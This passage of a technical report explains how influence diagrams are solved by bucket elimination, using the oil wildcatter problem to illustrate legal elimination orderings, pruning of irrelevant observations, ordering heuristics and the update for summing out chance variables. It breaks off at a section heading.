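# Solving influence diagrams by bucket elimination

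## Influence diagrams, policies and maximum expected utility

An influence diagram is a graphical model of a decision problem under uncertainty. It shows which choices the decision maker faces, which events are left to chance, what the decision maker will know when making each choice, and how much each outcome is worth. Solving the diagram means finding the policy, or rule for making the choices, with the highest expected utility, which is the average payoff weighted by probability. Bucket elimination, a procedure Rina Dechter introduced in 1996, solves the diagram by removing its variables one at a time.

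According to Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, the Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute first used influence diagrams in 1973, in a consulting project for the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The group modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to see whether the agency should allocate more intelligence resources. A colleague named Miller invented the drawing convention, Ronald Howard coined the name, and a paper by Howard and James Matheson became the standard reference. For some years analysts mainly used the diagram as a compact way to describe a problem, then had it converted into a decision tree, which has a separate path for every possible course of events. Each added variable multiplies the size of the tree but adds only one node and one table to the diagram, so analysts had an obvious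 incentive to solve the diagram directly.

### Nodes, arcs and tables

The graph is directed and acyclic, so following its arcs in the direction of their arrows never leads back to the starting node. It has three kinds of node. A chance node, drawn as an oval, stands for a variable whose value the decision maker does not control. A decision node, drawn as a rectangle, stands for a choice among a fixed list of actions. A utility node, drawn as a diamond, stands for a payoff and has no outgoing arcs.

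The meaning of an arc depends on the node it enters, and Hansen, Shi and Kastrantas (2022) name three types in *Strategy Graphs for Influence Diagrams*. Conditional arcs enter chance nodes and express probabilistic dependence. Functional arcs enter utility nodes and show which variables the payoff depends on. Informational arcs enter decision nodes and show only which variables' values the decision maker knows when deciding, so they carry no probabilities.

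Every chance variable has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its values for each combination of values of its parents (the nodes with arcs into it). If the variable has no parents, the table is a single list of probabilities. These tables work as they do in a Bayesian network, the standard graphical model of uncertain quantities without decisions. Once the decisions are fixed, multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete outcome.

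Every utility node likewise has a table, with one number for each combination of its parents' values. A table's scope is the set of variables it depends on. If a diagram has several utility tables, the total utility of an outcome is the sum of their values for that outcome. Jensen and Nielsen (2013), in *Probabilistic decision graphs for optimization under uncertainty*, remark that this also covers products of positive utilities, since logarithms turn a product into a sum. However, taking logarithms can change which gamble is better. An even chance of 1 or 9 has an expected value of 5, which beats a certain 4, but on a logarithmic scale the gamble is equivalent to a certain 3 and loses to the certain 4.

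Two assumptions about time complete the model. First, the decisions come in a fixed order, which requires a directed path through all the decision nodes in the graph. Second, under the no-forgetting assumption, the decision maker remembers everything known or chosen at earlier decisions, even if the graph has no arc to show it. Jensen and Nielsen illustrate this with a simplified poker game, in which a player changes cards twice and then decides whether to call. By the final decision the player knows their three successive hands, both of their own card changes and everything the opponent has visibly done. The two earlier hands turn out to be irrelevant to the final decision, although the player still remembers them.

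### The oil wildcatter

The standard small example concerns an oil wildcatter, a prospector who must decide whether to drill at a site without knowing what lies underneath. Before drilling, the wildcatter may pay for a seismic test. The problem has four variables:

- T, the decision whether to test, with values yes and no;
- S, the test result, a chance variable with values closed, open, diffuse and notest;
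- D, the decision whether to drill, with values yes and no;
- O, the amount of oil, a chance variable with values dry, wet and soaking.

A closed reflection pattern indicates a lot of oil, an open pattern some, and a diffuse pattern almost none. Arcs run from O and T into S because the result depends on the oil and on whether there was a test. Arcs from S and T into D show what the wildcatter knows when deciding whether to drill. Bielza and colleagues point out that the arc from T to D could be left out because no-forgetting implies it. The two utility tables are U₁(T), the cost of testing, and U₂(O, D), the proceeds of drilling.

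| | Dry | Wet | Soaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this oil content, P(O) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability of a closed pattern, if tested | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Probability of an open pattern, if tested | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Probability of a diffuse pattern, if tested | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Payoff from drilling | −70 | 50 | 200 |
| Payoff from not drilling | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing costs 10, so U₁ is −10 for yes and 0 for no. Without a test, S takes the value notest with probability 1 whatever the oil content.

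The payoffs appear in *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams* (Marinescu, Razak and Wilson, 2012), which reports a maximum expected utility of 22.5. The probabilities appear in an example script for the Bayes Net Toolbox, a Matlab package; GeneNetwork hosts a copy. The script takes the problem from a textbook by Robert Cowell and colleagues, labels the diffuse pattern "no structure", and checks that two exact solvers both return 22.5. *Order-of-Magnitude Influence Diagrams* (Marinescu and Wilson, 2012), first presented in 2011, has the same story, graph and best plan, but reports a maximum of 42.75. The two versions must therefore use different tables, and their numbers should not be mixed.

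The model needs the value notest because an influence diagram fixes in advance which variables the decision maker observes before each decision, and here the wildcatter sees a seismic pattern only after paying for a test. Jensen and Nielsen describe the usual workaround, which is to give the test result an extra value meaning that there was no test. This makes the model larger. Bielza and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to build a nuclear reactor, where a decision tree that follows only the possible courses of events has 21 paths and the influence diagram with its dummy value expands into 144.

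### Decision rules and policies

The right action may depend on the test, so a solution must be more than a single choice to drill or not. A decision rule is a table that gives one action for each combination of facts the decision maker might know when making a decision. A policy is a list of decision rules, one for every decision in the diagram. This report always uses "policy" for the whole list, but Hansen and colleagues, like Jensen and Nielsen, call the list a strategy and use "policy" for a single rule.

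The wildcatter's rule for T has a single entry, since nothing is known beforehand. The rule for D has an entry for each combination of T and S.

Marinescu and colleagues define the expected utility of a policy, written Δ, as

$$EU_\Delta=\sum_{\mathbf X}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_i\times\sum_{j=1}^{r}U_j\Big]_\Delta$$

Here **X** is the set of all chance variables, $P_1,\dots,P_n$ are the probability tables and $U_1,\dots,U_r$ are the utility tables. The subscript Δ on the bracket means that each decision is replaced by the action the policy prescribes. The formula multiplies the probability of each combination of chance variable values by its total utility, then sums the results.

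Take the policy "test, then drill if the pattern is closed or open". A closed pattern occurs together with dry, wet and soaking ground with probabilities 0.05, 0.09 and 0.10, each the product of two entries in the table above. Drilling in those cases contributes

0.05 × (−70) + 0.09 × 50 + 0.10 × 200 = 21.

For an open pattern, the probabilities are 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08, and the contribution is 11.5. After a diffuse pattern, the wildcatter does not drill and earns nothing. The test always costs 10, so the expected utility is 21 + 11.5 − 10 = 22.5.

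There are 512 policies to compare. T has two values and S has four, so the rule for D has eight entries with two possible actions each. That makes 2⁸ = 256 rules for D, each of which can be combined with either choice for T. Many of these policies differ only in entries for situations that cannot arise, such as a closed pattern without a test. Marinescu and colleagues write the rule for D as a function of S alone, which reduces the count to 32. This loses nothing because the value of S shows whether there was a test. If one also ignores what the wildcatter would have done after the other choice for T, only ten distinct plans remain.

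| Test? | Drill when | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Closed or open | 22.5 |
| No | Always | 20 |
| Yes | Closed only | 11 |
| Yes | Any pattern | 10 |
| Yes | Open only | 1.5 |
| No | Never | 0 |
| Yes | Closed or diffuse | −1.5 |
| Yes | Never | −10 |
| Yes | Open or diffuse | −11 |
| Yes | Diffuse only | −22.5 |

The best plan has an expected utility only 2.5 higher than drilling without the test. The test is useful only because it can reveal the diffuse pattern, where drilling would lower the expected utility by 12.5. The wildcatter should therefore be willing to pay up to 12.5 for the test.

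Listing plans works here because the problem is tiny. In general, a decision with k actions and N possible states of knowledge has k^N decision rules, and each observed variable multiplies N by the number of values it can take. Hansen and colleagues use an example with a single decision, how heavily to spray a wheat field against mildew. The farmer sees two noisy indicators with four values each, giving 16 states of knowledge, and has four possible treatments, so there are 4¹⁶ rules, about 4.3 billion. A diagram in Jensen and Nielsen's survey has four decisions, and by the last one the decision maker knows the values of eleven other variables. Even if each variable had only two values, a rule for that decision would have 2,048 entries, and with two actions the number of possible rules would have 617 digits.

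### The maximum expected utility

The maximum expected utility (MEU) is the highest expected utility that any policy achieves. It is possible to write it without mentioning policies at all. Let $D_1,\dots,D_m$ be the decisions in order, and sort the chance variables by when the decision maker observes them. The set $I_0$ holds those observed before the first decision, $I_1$ those observed between the first and the second, and so on. The last set, $I_m$, holds whatever is still unobserved when the last decision is made. Marinescu, Lee and Dechter (2021), in *A New Bounding Scheme for Influence Diagrams*, state the result in the same form as the 2012 paper:

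$$MEU=\sum_{I_0}\max_{D_1}\cdots\sum_{I_{m-1}}\max_{D_m}\sum_{I_m}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_i\times\sum_{j=1}^{r}U_j\Big)$$

Summing over a set means adding the terms for every combination of values of its variables, and maximising over a decision means keeping the value of the best action. The operators apply from the inside out, so the rightmost sum is computed first. Their order from left to right is the order in which the decision maker encounters events.

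In the wildcatter's problem nothing is observed before the test decision, so $I_0$ is empty. The first decision is T, the set $I_1$ contains S, the second decision is D, and $I_2$ contains O. The formula becomes

$$MEU=\max_{T}\sum_{S}\max_{D}\sum_{O}P(O)\,P(S\mid O,T)\,\big(U_1(T)+U_2(O,D)\big)$$

The innermost sum averages over O, which the wildcatter does not know when choosing D. The maximisation over D then picks the better action for each combination of T and S. The sum over S averages over the possible test results, which are still unknown when T is chosen, and the maximisation over T picks the better of the two initial actions.

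This equals the best value over all policies because a decision rule can prescribe a different action in each state of knowledge, so the best rule can be found by choosing the best action for each state separately. The wildcatter compares drilling with not drilling eight times, once for each combination of T and S, and testing with not testing once, instead of comparing 512 policies. The mildew farmer makes 16 choices among four treatments instead of comparing 4.3 billion rules. The order of the operators matters, though, because swapping a sum and a maximisation can change the result.

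The formula removes one source of exponential growth but leaves another, because the expression in the large brackets has a value for every combination of all the variables. That means 48 values for the wildcatter (2 × 4 × 2 × 3), but over a billion for a diagram with thirty two-valued variables. The individual tables are usually far smaller. None of the wildcatter's four tables involves more than three variables, and U₁ involves only one. An efficient method has to work with these small tables and delay multiplying them together for as long as possible.

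### From dynamic programming to bucket elimination

Umberto Bertelè and Francesco Brioschi set out that idea in *Nonserial Dynamic Programming* in 1972, before influence diagrams existed. Ordinary dynamic programming works backwards through a chain of stages. Nonserial dynamic programming also handles problems whose parts connect in more complicated ways. It eliminates one variable at a time and records in a new table how that variable affects those that remain.

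Researchers developed similar procedures for solving influence diagrams in several ways. Scott Olmsted described how to solve a diagram directly by reversing arcs, and Ross Shachter published the first evaluation algorithm, also based on arc reversal, in 1986. Joseph Tatman and Shachter made the link with dynamic programming explicit in 1990. In 1992, Prakash Shenoy introduced a more abstract calculus of tables he called valuations. In 1994, Frank Jensen, Finn Jensen and Søren Dittmer showed how to turn an influence diagram into a junction tree, a tree of clusters of variables that exchange tables.

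The literature was hard for a newcomer to follow. Dechter (2013), in *Bucket elimination*, a paper first presented in 1996, complained that terminology and implementations varied enormously and that some of the ideas were translations of each other. The paper proposed a single, simple scheme that orders the variables, gives each one a bucket, and places every table in the bucket of the latest variable it contains. The scheme then processes the buckets from last to first, combining the tables in each bucket, eliminating its variable, and moving the resulting table to an earlier bucket. With small changes, the same procedure computes the probability of an event given some evidence, the most probable explanation of that evidence, or the most probable values of a chosen few variables. Dechter claimed only to give a concise and uniform account of the underlying ideas, not to have originated them.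 The account was also practical, since a student implemented the version for computing probabilities within a few weeks of first encountering it.

The version for decisions, elim-meu, was the most complicated of the set, and it solved a narrower problem than the one defined above. Its decision variables had to be root nodes, meaning nodes with no incoming arcs. No informational arc could enter a decision, so no choice could depend on an observation made along the way. All the decisions came first in the ordering, and the output was one assignment of actions, a fixed plan to carry out whatever happened. (Dechter did note that maximisations and sums could be interleaved to some degree.)

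In the wildcatter example, fixing both actions in advance leaves only four plans. Drilling without a test is worth 20, drilling after a test 10, doing nothing 0, and testing and then not drilling −10. The best fixed plan is therefore worth 20, while the best policy is worth 22.5. The best fixed plan would never include the test at any positive price, because the result could not change the decision about drilling.

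Four years later, Dechter (2000), in *A New Perspective on Algorithms for Optimizing Policies under Uncertainty*, kept the buckets but maximised expected utility over policies, which the abstract describes as possible ways of reacting to observations about an uncertain state of the world. Dechter also related the algorithm's complexity to the structure of the graph and offered an improved variant of the existing algorithms, with the largest gains where the probability tables link few variables. Once decisions can depend on observations, they can no longer all come first in the ordering. Each decision must come after the variables already observed when it is made and before those still hidden, so the wildcatter's ordering is T, S, D, O.

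## Choosing a legal elimination ordering

With only four variables, the ordering T, S, D, O is easy to find by inspection. A diagram with dozens of variables needs a general rule, which is based on when the decision maker learns the value of each chance variable.

### Sorting the variables into blocks

The sets $I_0,\dots,I_m$ in the formula for the MEU are the blocks of the ordering. If $D_k$ is the first decision that a chance variable has an arc into, the variable belongs to $I_{k-1}$. Its arcs into later decisions make no difference because of no-forgetting. A chance variable with no arc into any decision goes into the last block, $I_m$.

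Jensen and Nielsen sort the variables in their poker game into blocks this way. The player's first hand and the opponent's first change of cards come before the player's first change. The player's second hand and the opponent's second change come before the player's second change. The player's final hand and the opponent's decision to call or fold come before the player's last decision. The opponent's three hands form the last block because they have no arcs into any of the player's decisions.

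The blocks and decisions together form a chain, in which ≺ means "comes before":

$$I_0\prec D_1\prec I_1\prec\cdots\prec D_m\prec I_m$$

This is a partial order, because it does not rank variables within the same block. Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer (2013), in *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees*, a paper first presented in 1994, show how the MEU formula follows from it by reasoning backwards. At the last decision, the decision maker knows every earlier decision and every block except $I_m$. The best available value is therefore

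$$\rho_m=\max_{D_m}\sum_{I_m}P(I_m\mid I_0,\dots,I_{m-1},D_1,\dots,D_m)\,U$$

where U is the total utility. At an earlier decision the calculation is the same, except that the value of acting well from the next decision onwards takes the place of U:

$$\rho_k=\max_{D_k}\sum_{I_k}P(I_k\mid I_0,\dots,I_{k-1},D_1,\dots,D_k)\,\rho_{k+1}$$

The MEU formula, with its alternating sums and maximisations, follows from substituting each ρ into the one before it, multiplying the conditional probabilities and averaging over $I_0$. The derivation requires that no decision influences a variable observed before it. Otherwise the probability of $I_k$ would depend on decisions not yet taken. On the graph, this condition means that no directed path leads from a later decision back to an earlier one.

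A legal elimination ordering is a list of all the variables that agrees with the chain. The list follows the order of events, and elimination starts from the end, so the ordering T, S, D, O means eliminating O first, then D, S and T. Some papers, including the one by Marinescu and Wilson, use "elimination ordering" for the sequence of removals, so their lists run the other way.

The wildcatter's variables have 24 possible orderings, of which only this one is legal, because no block contains more than one variable. Larger diagrams leave more choice. The main example of Jensen and colleagues has four decisions and twelve chance variables, in blocks of one, two, zero, one and eight. That allows 2! × 8! = 80,640 legal orderings, out of about 21 trillion. Swapping the maximisations for the second and third decisions would also leave the MEU unchanged, because the decision maker observes nothing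 between them.

### What an illegal order computes

Hansen (2021), in *An integrated approach to solving influence diagrams and finite-horizon partially observable decision*, processes, sets out the algebra behind these rules. Two sums can change places, and so can two maximisations, but in general a sum and a maximisation cannot. For any table f(s, d), where s is a chance outcome and d an action,

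$$\sum_s\max_d f(s,d)\;\ge\;\max_d\sum_s f(s,d)$$

To prove this, let $d^*$ be the action with the largest total, so that the right side equals $\sum_s f(s,d^*)$. For each outcome $s$, $\max_d f(s,d)\ge f(s,d^*)$, and summing over all outcomes gives the inequality. The two sides are equal only if one action is best for every outcome. The decision maker chooses after seeing $s$ on the left side and before seeing it on the right.

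In the wildcatter example, the value of testing depends on whether the drilling decision can vary with the pattern the test reveals. After a test, drilling contributes 21 if the pattern is closed, 11.5 if it is open and −12.5 if it is diffuse, and not drilling contributes 0. Choosing separately for each pattern gives 21 + 11.5 + 0 = 32.5, or 22.5 after subtracting the test's cost of 10. If one choice must cover all three patterns, drilling is better than not drilling and gives 21 + 11.5 − 12.5 = 20, or 10 after the same cost.

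Suppose a program uses the illegal ordering T, D, S, O, which sums out S before maximising over D. It computes a value of 10 for testing, as we just did, and 20 for not testing, so it returns 20 and the policy of drilling without a test. The value 20 is that of the best fixed plan, because this ordering chooses D without using the test result.

The ordering T, S, O, D has the opposite fault. The program maximises over D before summing out O, so it picks the better action separately for dry, wet and soaking ground. The payoffs are then 0, 50 and 200, and the average is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 55. The program again recommends skipping the test, because a driller who already knows the oil content has nothing to learn from it. No real policy achieves 55, but the figure is useful as the value of the problem with perfect information. It exceeds the 20 from drilling blind by 35, so the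 wildcatter should pay up to 35 for a survey that is never wrong, compared with 12.5 for the seismic test.

| Ordering | Order of elimination | Result | What the driller knows when choosing D |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, D, S, O | O, S, D, T | 20 | Only whether there was a test |
| T, S, D, O | O, D, S, T | 22.5 | Also the test result |
| T, S, O, D | D, O, S, T | 55 | Also the oil content |

In every diagram, eliminating an observation before the decision that uses it can only lower the result, and eliminating a decision before a variable hidden from the decision maker can only raise it. The remaining sums and maximisations preserve the direction of the error, since raising an entry in a table of values never lowers a sum or a maximum.

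Moving S ahead of T is a different kind of mistake because it breaks the condition that no decision influences an earlier observation. In the ordering S, T, D, O, the wildcatter sees the test result before deciding whether to test. The calculation returns 46.6, which is not the value of any decision problem. It uses probabilities for S that add up to 1.59, with 0.24 for the closed pattern and 0.35 for the open pattern from the case with a test, and 1 for notest from the case without one.

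All three illegal calculations run to the end and return plausible numbers, so a program should check the ordering before it starts. (Hansen's own algorithm does eliminate some decisions early, but it keeps track of the decision maker's beliefs about the hidden variables in order to do so.)

### Removing variables and observations that cannot matter

Some parts of a diagram have no effect on the best policy and are worth deleting before choosing an ordering. The simplest case is a barren node, a chance or decision variable with no outgoing arcs, or with arcs only to other barren nodes. Suppose a laboratory analyses a rock sample from the wildcatter's site, but the report arrives after drilling and affects no payoff. For each oil content, the probabilities of the possible reports add up to 1, so summing out the report multiplies everything else by 1, and the variable and its table can be deleted.

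An observation can be useless even if it has an arc into a decision and so is not barren. Nilsson and Lauritzen (2013), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, give a test for this that uses only the graph, once all the arcs that no-forgetting implies have been added. The arc from an observation X to a decision D is unnecessary if, given D and its other parents, X is independent of all the utility nodes descended from D, because X then cannot change the best action.

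The criterion for independence is d-separation, which requires every path between the two nodes to be blocked, whatever the direction of its arcs. A known node blocks a path unless two arcs on the path meet head to head at that node. A node where two arcs do meet head to head blocks the path only if neither it nor any of its descendants is known.

Suppose the price of the seismic test, W, is uncertain, and the wildcatter learns it before deciding whether to drill. W affects U₁, the cost of testing, but drilling affects only U₂. Once the wildcatter knows T and S, W gives no further information about the oil, so it is a sunk cost and irrelevant to D.

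Dropping the arc from W to D allows more orderings. With the arc, W and S share a block, and the legal orderings are T, S, W, D, O and T, W, S, D, O. Without it, W joins O in the last block, so a program can sum W out first, which replaces P(W) and U₁(T, W) with a small table of expected costs for T. The two earlier orderings still give the right answer, so W can go anywhere after T. W cannot go before T, because the wildcatter would then know the price when deciding whether to test.

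The saving is sometimes exponential. In *From influence diagrams to multi-operator cluster DAGs*, Pralet, Schiex and Verfaillie (2012) construct an example in which the decision maker takes n decisions, observes a chance variable y, and then takes one last decision. One payoff table links y to the first decision, and n others link the last decision to each of the earlier ones. Under the original order, the last decision must be eliminated first, which combines all n of those tables. If n is 10 and every variable has two values, the combined table has 2¹¹ = 2,048 entries. But y has no bearing on the last decision, so the observation can be dropped. It is then legal to sum out y first and perform the maximisations in any order. If the last decision is eliminated after all the others, no step involves more than two variables, or four entries.

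Intuition is unreliable for judging which observations are irrelevant. In the poker game, a player's own second change of cards is relevant to estimating the opponent's hand, even though it cannot affect which cards the opponent holds. Jensen and Nielsen explain that the opponent saw how many cards the player changed before deciding to call. If the player changed none, which suggests a strong hand, an opponent who calls anyway probably has a strong hand too.

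Nilsson and Lauritzen test the decisions from last to first. In their four-decision example, the first and third decisions are irrelevant to the fourth. Once the arc from the third to the fourth is removed, the third can influence only one utility. The first decision is irrelevant to that utility too, so another arc can be removed. A program that worked from first to last would test the third decision while that decision still had a path to the fourth decision's payoffs, and might keep an unnecessary arc. Removing arcs can also create new barren nodes, as *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (2011) points out, so a program should look for those again afterwards. The procedure takes polynomial time and leaves the MEU unchanged.

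In the same example, the largest group of variables the solver must handle together falls from six to four. With two-valued variables, the table for that group would have 16 entries instead of 64. Not all of the reduction comes from pruning, because Nilsson and Lauritzen also solve for one decision at a time. This frees them from the temporal order but usually requires more passes through the diagram.

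The graphical test can fail to identify irrelevant observations because it ignores the numbers in the tables. For example, it keeps the arc from T to D, although in the wildcatter's tables the value of S already shows whether the site was tested. It has to keep that arc because other tables on the same graph would make T essential. In Hansen's version of the problem, S has no notest value and an untested site produces each of the three patterns with probability 1/3, so the driller must know T to tell a real result from a meaningless one.

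### Choosing an order within a block

The variables within a block can be eliminated in any order because two sums can be swapped. The order doesn't affect the answer, but it can greatly affect the amount of work. Eliminating a variable combines all the tables that contain it into a new table over its neighbours, the other variables in those tables. A graph that links every pair of variables with a table in common can represent this process. Each elimination links all the variable's neighbours to one another and then deletes the variable. The new table's size grows exponentially with the number of neighbours, so the amount of work depends on how many neighbours each variable has when it is eliminated.

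*Node deletion sequences in influence diagrams using genetic algorithms* (Gómez and Bielza, 2004) gives a small example with seven variables and three possible deletion sequences. All three lead to the same optimal solution, but their peak storage is 77, 97 and 185 numbers. The original diagram already requires 77, so the best sequence never needs more space than it starts with. In a real diagram for managing jaundice in newborns at a Madrid hospital, with 62 nodes and 169 arcs, the peak was about 30 trillion numbers. These figures are for Shachter's arc-reversal algorithm and do not apply exactly to bucket elimination, but the same kind of growth occurs in both.

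Finding the best ordering is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Programs therefore usually rely on greedy rules. Starting with the last block, the program scores each remaining variable, eliminates the one with the lowest score, updates the graph and repeats. When the block is empty, it eliminates the decision before it and moves on to the next block. Madsen and Butz, in *On the Importance of Elimination Heuristics in Lazy Propagation*, define several scores, including these three:

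- minimum size counts the variable's neighbours;
- minimum fill counts the new links that eliminating the variable would add between its neighbours;
- minimum weight counts the entries in the combined table, including the variable itself.

The three rules can disagree completely. Suppose that X, Y and Z are two-valued variables in the same block, with the following neighbours.

| Variable | Neighbours | New links needed | Entries in the combined table |
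|---|---|---|---|
| X | Two, with ten values each | 1 | 200 |
| Y | Three, with two values each | 3 | 16 |
| Z | Four, with two values each | 0 | 32 |

Minimum size would eliminate X first, minimum fill Z, and minimum weight Y. Each rule is based only on the next elimination, and Madsen and Butz give an example with only six variables in which every rule they consider fails to find the best order.

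The experiments used Bayesian networks, not influence diagrams, and the program first built a junction tree that fixed much of the elimination order. The rule used to build the tree mattered more than the rule used to choose an order within a good tree, which made little difference to the running time. For one network, minimum size produced a largest table of 17 million entries, compared with 1.6 million for a rule based on weight. For two others, the largest table under minimum size was 1.8 and 1.4 times as big as under the weight rule. Minimum size ignores how many values each variable has, so larger tables are to be expected.

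Weight is a good measure only if the program stores every entry of every table. In *Heuristics for determining the elimination ordering*, Cabañas, Cano and colleagues (2013) stored the tables as binary trees instead, and reduced the storage needed with two rules designed for that format.

*Improvements to variable elimination and symbolic probabilistic inference for evaluating influence diagrams* (Cabañas, Cano and colleagues, 2016) provides the most direct evidence for influence diagrams. They solved 18 diagrams from the literature, including two medical applications, a maze, a poker game and two versions of the oil wildcatter, 100 times each with every method. For ordinary variable elimination, they tested minimum size and minimum weight but not minimum fill. The total times for the two differed by about 0.1%. Multiplying the tables in a better order at each elimination helped more, cutting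 the total by 12%, to 15.3 seconds.

This near-tie is weaker evidence than 18 diagrams would suggest. In three of them, including both versions of the wildcatter, no block has more than one variable, so there is only one legal ordering and every rule produces it. The two medical diagrams and the maze account for about 98% of the 15.3 seconds, so the other fifteen barely affect the totals.

The choice of rule mattered much more for the other method in the study, symbolic probabilistic inference. This method respects the same blocks but chooses which two tables to combine next, rather than which variable to eliminate. Its basic form took a total of 21.5 seconds with minimum size, 35.1 with minimum weight and 345.1 with a third rule, minimum utility, which also takes account of the utility tables that a step would bring in. The researchers then allowed the method to sum a variable out of a single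 table without first combining it with another, and to skip sums that must equal 1. With these changes, minimum utility became the fastest rule, at 16.4 seconds, against 31.7 for minimum size and 69.3 for minimum weight. A rule's ranking can therefore depend on how the method is implemented.

With its best settings, symbolic inference was faster than variable elimination on 10 of the 18 diagrams. It solved the larger medical diagram in 6.2 seconds, compared with 10.3 for variable elimination, but took 8.3 seconds on the maze, compared with 3.5.

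In 16 of the 18 cases, the method with fewer arithmetic operations was also faster, so a program can predict the faster method with little computation. Cabañas and colleagues count the operations in a dry run that tracks the scopes of the tables without computing their entries. For the larger medical diagram, this took 0.075 seconds for both methods together. The same approach works for choosing an ordering for bucket elimination. A program can try each greedy rule on the scopes alone, count the table entries that each ordering would create, and do the real calculation with the ordering that creates the fewest.

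## Top-down pass: summing out chance variables

The program first sorts the tables into buckets. The top-down pass then eliminates the variables in the ordering T, S, D, O one at a time, starting with O, and the number left after the last elimination is the MEU.

### Placing the tables in buckets

Each table goes into the bucket of the variable in its scope that comes last in the ordering. In the wildcatter problem, O is last, so the tables that contain it, P(O), P(S | O, T) and U₂(O, D), go into bucket O. U₁(T) goes into bucket T. Buckets D and S start empty.

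A table's bucket depends only on its scope. P(S | O, T) does not belong in bucket S, even though it is the table attached to S in the diagram. If it were placed there, the program would sum out O without it, and O would still be present when the program reached bucket S.

Dechter writes λ for every probability table and θ for every utility table, whether it comes with the diagram or from an earlier elimination. New tables follow the same placement rule as the original ones, so when the program reaches a bucket, that bucket contains every remaining table that involves its variable. The program doesn't need to search the other buckets.

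### The update for a chance variable

Suppose the next variable to eliminate is a chance variable X, so the innermost operation in the MEU formula is a sum over X. Let p be the product of the probability components in X's bucket, and u the sum of its utility components. Let P′ be the product of all the other remaining probability components, and U′ the sum of all the other remaining utility components. Neither P′ nor U′ depends on X, so both can move outside the sum:

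$$\sum_X P'\,p\,(U'+u)=P'\Big(U'\sum_X p+\sum_X p\,u\Big)$$

The two sums on the right are new tables without X:

$$\lambda_X=\sum_X p,\qquad \psi_X=\sum_X p\,u$$

The expression is now $P'(U'\lambda_X+\psi_X)$. X has gone, but so has the original form, a product of probabilities multiplied by a sum of utilities, and the next elimination needs that form. Taking out $\lambda_X$ as a common factor restores it:

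$$P'\,\lambda_X\Big(U'+\frac{\psi_X}{\lambda_X}\Big)$$

The new probability component is therefore $\lambda_X$, and the new utility component is

$$\theta_X=\frac{\psi_X}{\lambda_X}=\frac{\sum_X p\,u}{\sum_X p}$$

The program removes the old tables from the bucket and places the two new ones. They may go to different buckets, because the scope of $\theta_X$ includes the variables in the bucket's utility tables, while the scope of $\lambda_X$ does not. If the bucket has no utility components, $\psi_X$ is 0 everywhere and the program places only $\lambda_X$.

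Dechter's 1996 paper uses θ for the undivided sum (written ψ above) in the derivation but for the quotient in the algorithm, which can confuse anyone implementing the method from the paper.

That paper derived the update for diagrams in which every decision is a root node and comes first in the ordering. *Lazy Evaluation of Symmetric Bayesian Decision Problems* (Madsen and Jensen, 2013; first presented in 1999) obtains the same formula without this restriction. The algebra only rearranges terms inside the innermost sum, so it works for any mixture of sums and maximisations to its left.

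### What the division means

In bucket O, p is P(O) P(S | O, T) and u is U₂(O, D). The only table outside the bucket is U₁(T). The new probability component is

$$\lambda_O(T,S)=\sum_O P(O)\,P(S\mid O,T)=P(S\mid T)$$

which is the probability of each test result. The new utility component is

$$\theta_O(T,S,D)=\sum_O\frac{P(O)\,P(S\mid O,T)}{P(S\mid T)}\,U_2(O,D)$$

By Bayes' theorem, the fraction equals P(O | S, T), the probability of each oil content once the driller knows the test result. So $\theta_O$ is a conditional expected utility, the average payoff from drilling or not drilling given what the driller knows.

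The division matters because the program next adds this table to U₁. The cost of testing is −10 whatever the test reveals, and drilling after a closed pattern is worth 87.5 on average. The undivided sum, 21, is 87.5 already multiplied by 0.24, the probability of a closed pattern. Testing, finding a closed pattern and drilling should contribute 0.24 × (−10 + 87.5) = 18.6 to the expected utility. Without the division, the program would compute 0.24 × (−10 + 21) = 2.64, weighting the drilling payoff by the same probability twice. Over all the patterns, it would value testing at about −0.94 and recommend drilling without a test, giving a plausible but wrong MEU of 20.

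The division is necessary only because utilities add. Madsen and Jensen point out that if the total utility were a product of tables, the program could treat utilities like probabilities, without dividing. They note that exponentiating can turn a sum into a product but, like taking logarithms, can change which policy is best.

### Bucket O in numbers

The program multiplies P(O) by P(S | O, T) for each oil content, then computes the two sums. The table shows the four situations that can occur.

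| Situation | p if dry | p if wet | p if soaking | λ | ψ for drilling | θ for drilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, closed | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 21 | 87.5 |
| Test, open | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 11.5 | 32.86 |
| Test, diffuse | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.41 | −12.5 | −30.49 |
| No test | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The value of θ for not drilling is 0 in every row, because U₂ is 0 whenever the wildcatter does not drill.

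In the first row, dividing each p by 0.24 gives probabilities of 5/24, 9/24 and 10/24 for dry, wet and soaking ground. The expected payoff from drilling is then (−70 × 5 + 50 × 9 + 200 × 10)/24 = 87.5. After a diffuse pattern, the probability of dry ground rises from 0.5 to 0.73, and drilling has an expected loss of about 30.

Two sums help catch mistakes. For either choice of T, the values of λ must add up to 1, since some result (or notest) is certain. The three values of ψ with a test must add up to 20, the value of drilling without one. A driller who always drills ignores the test result, so averaging over the results must give the same value.

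Hansen's version of the problem also illustrates the division. In it, an untested site shows each pattern with probability 1/3. Without a test, each pattern has λ = 1/3 and ψ = 6.67, and the quotient is always 20, so a meaningless pattern correctly leaves the value of drilling unchanged.

The scope of $\lambda_O$ is T and S, so it goes into bucket S. The scope of $\theta_O$ is T, S and D, so it goes into bucket D.

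| Bucket | At the start | After eliminating O |
|---|---|---|
| O | P(O), P(S \| O, T), U₂(O, D) | – |
| D | – | $\theta_O(T,S,D)$ |
| S | – | $\lambda_O(T,S)$ |
| T | U₁(T) | U₁(T) |

What is left to compute is

$$MEU=\max_T\sum_S\max_D\;\lambda_O(T,S)\,\big(U_1(T)+\theta_O(T,S,D)\big)$$

The program next processes bucket D, where it chooses the better action for each combination of T and S. When it reaches S, it applies the update above again.

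### Impossible combinations

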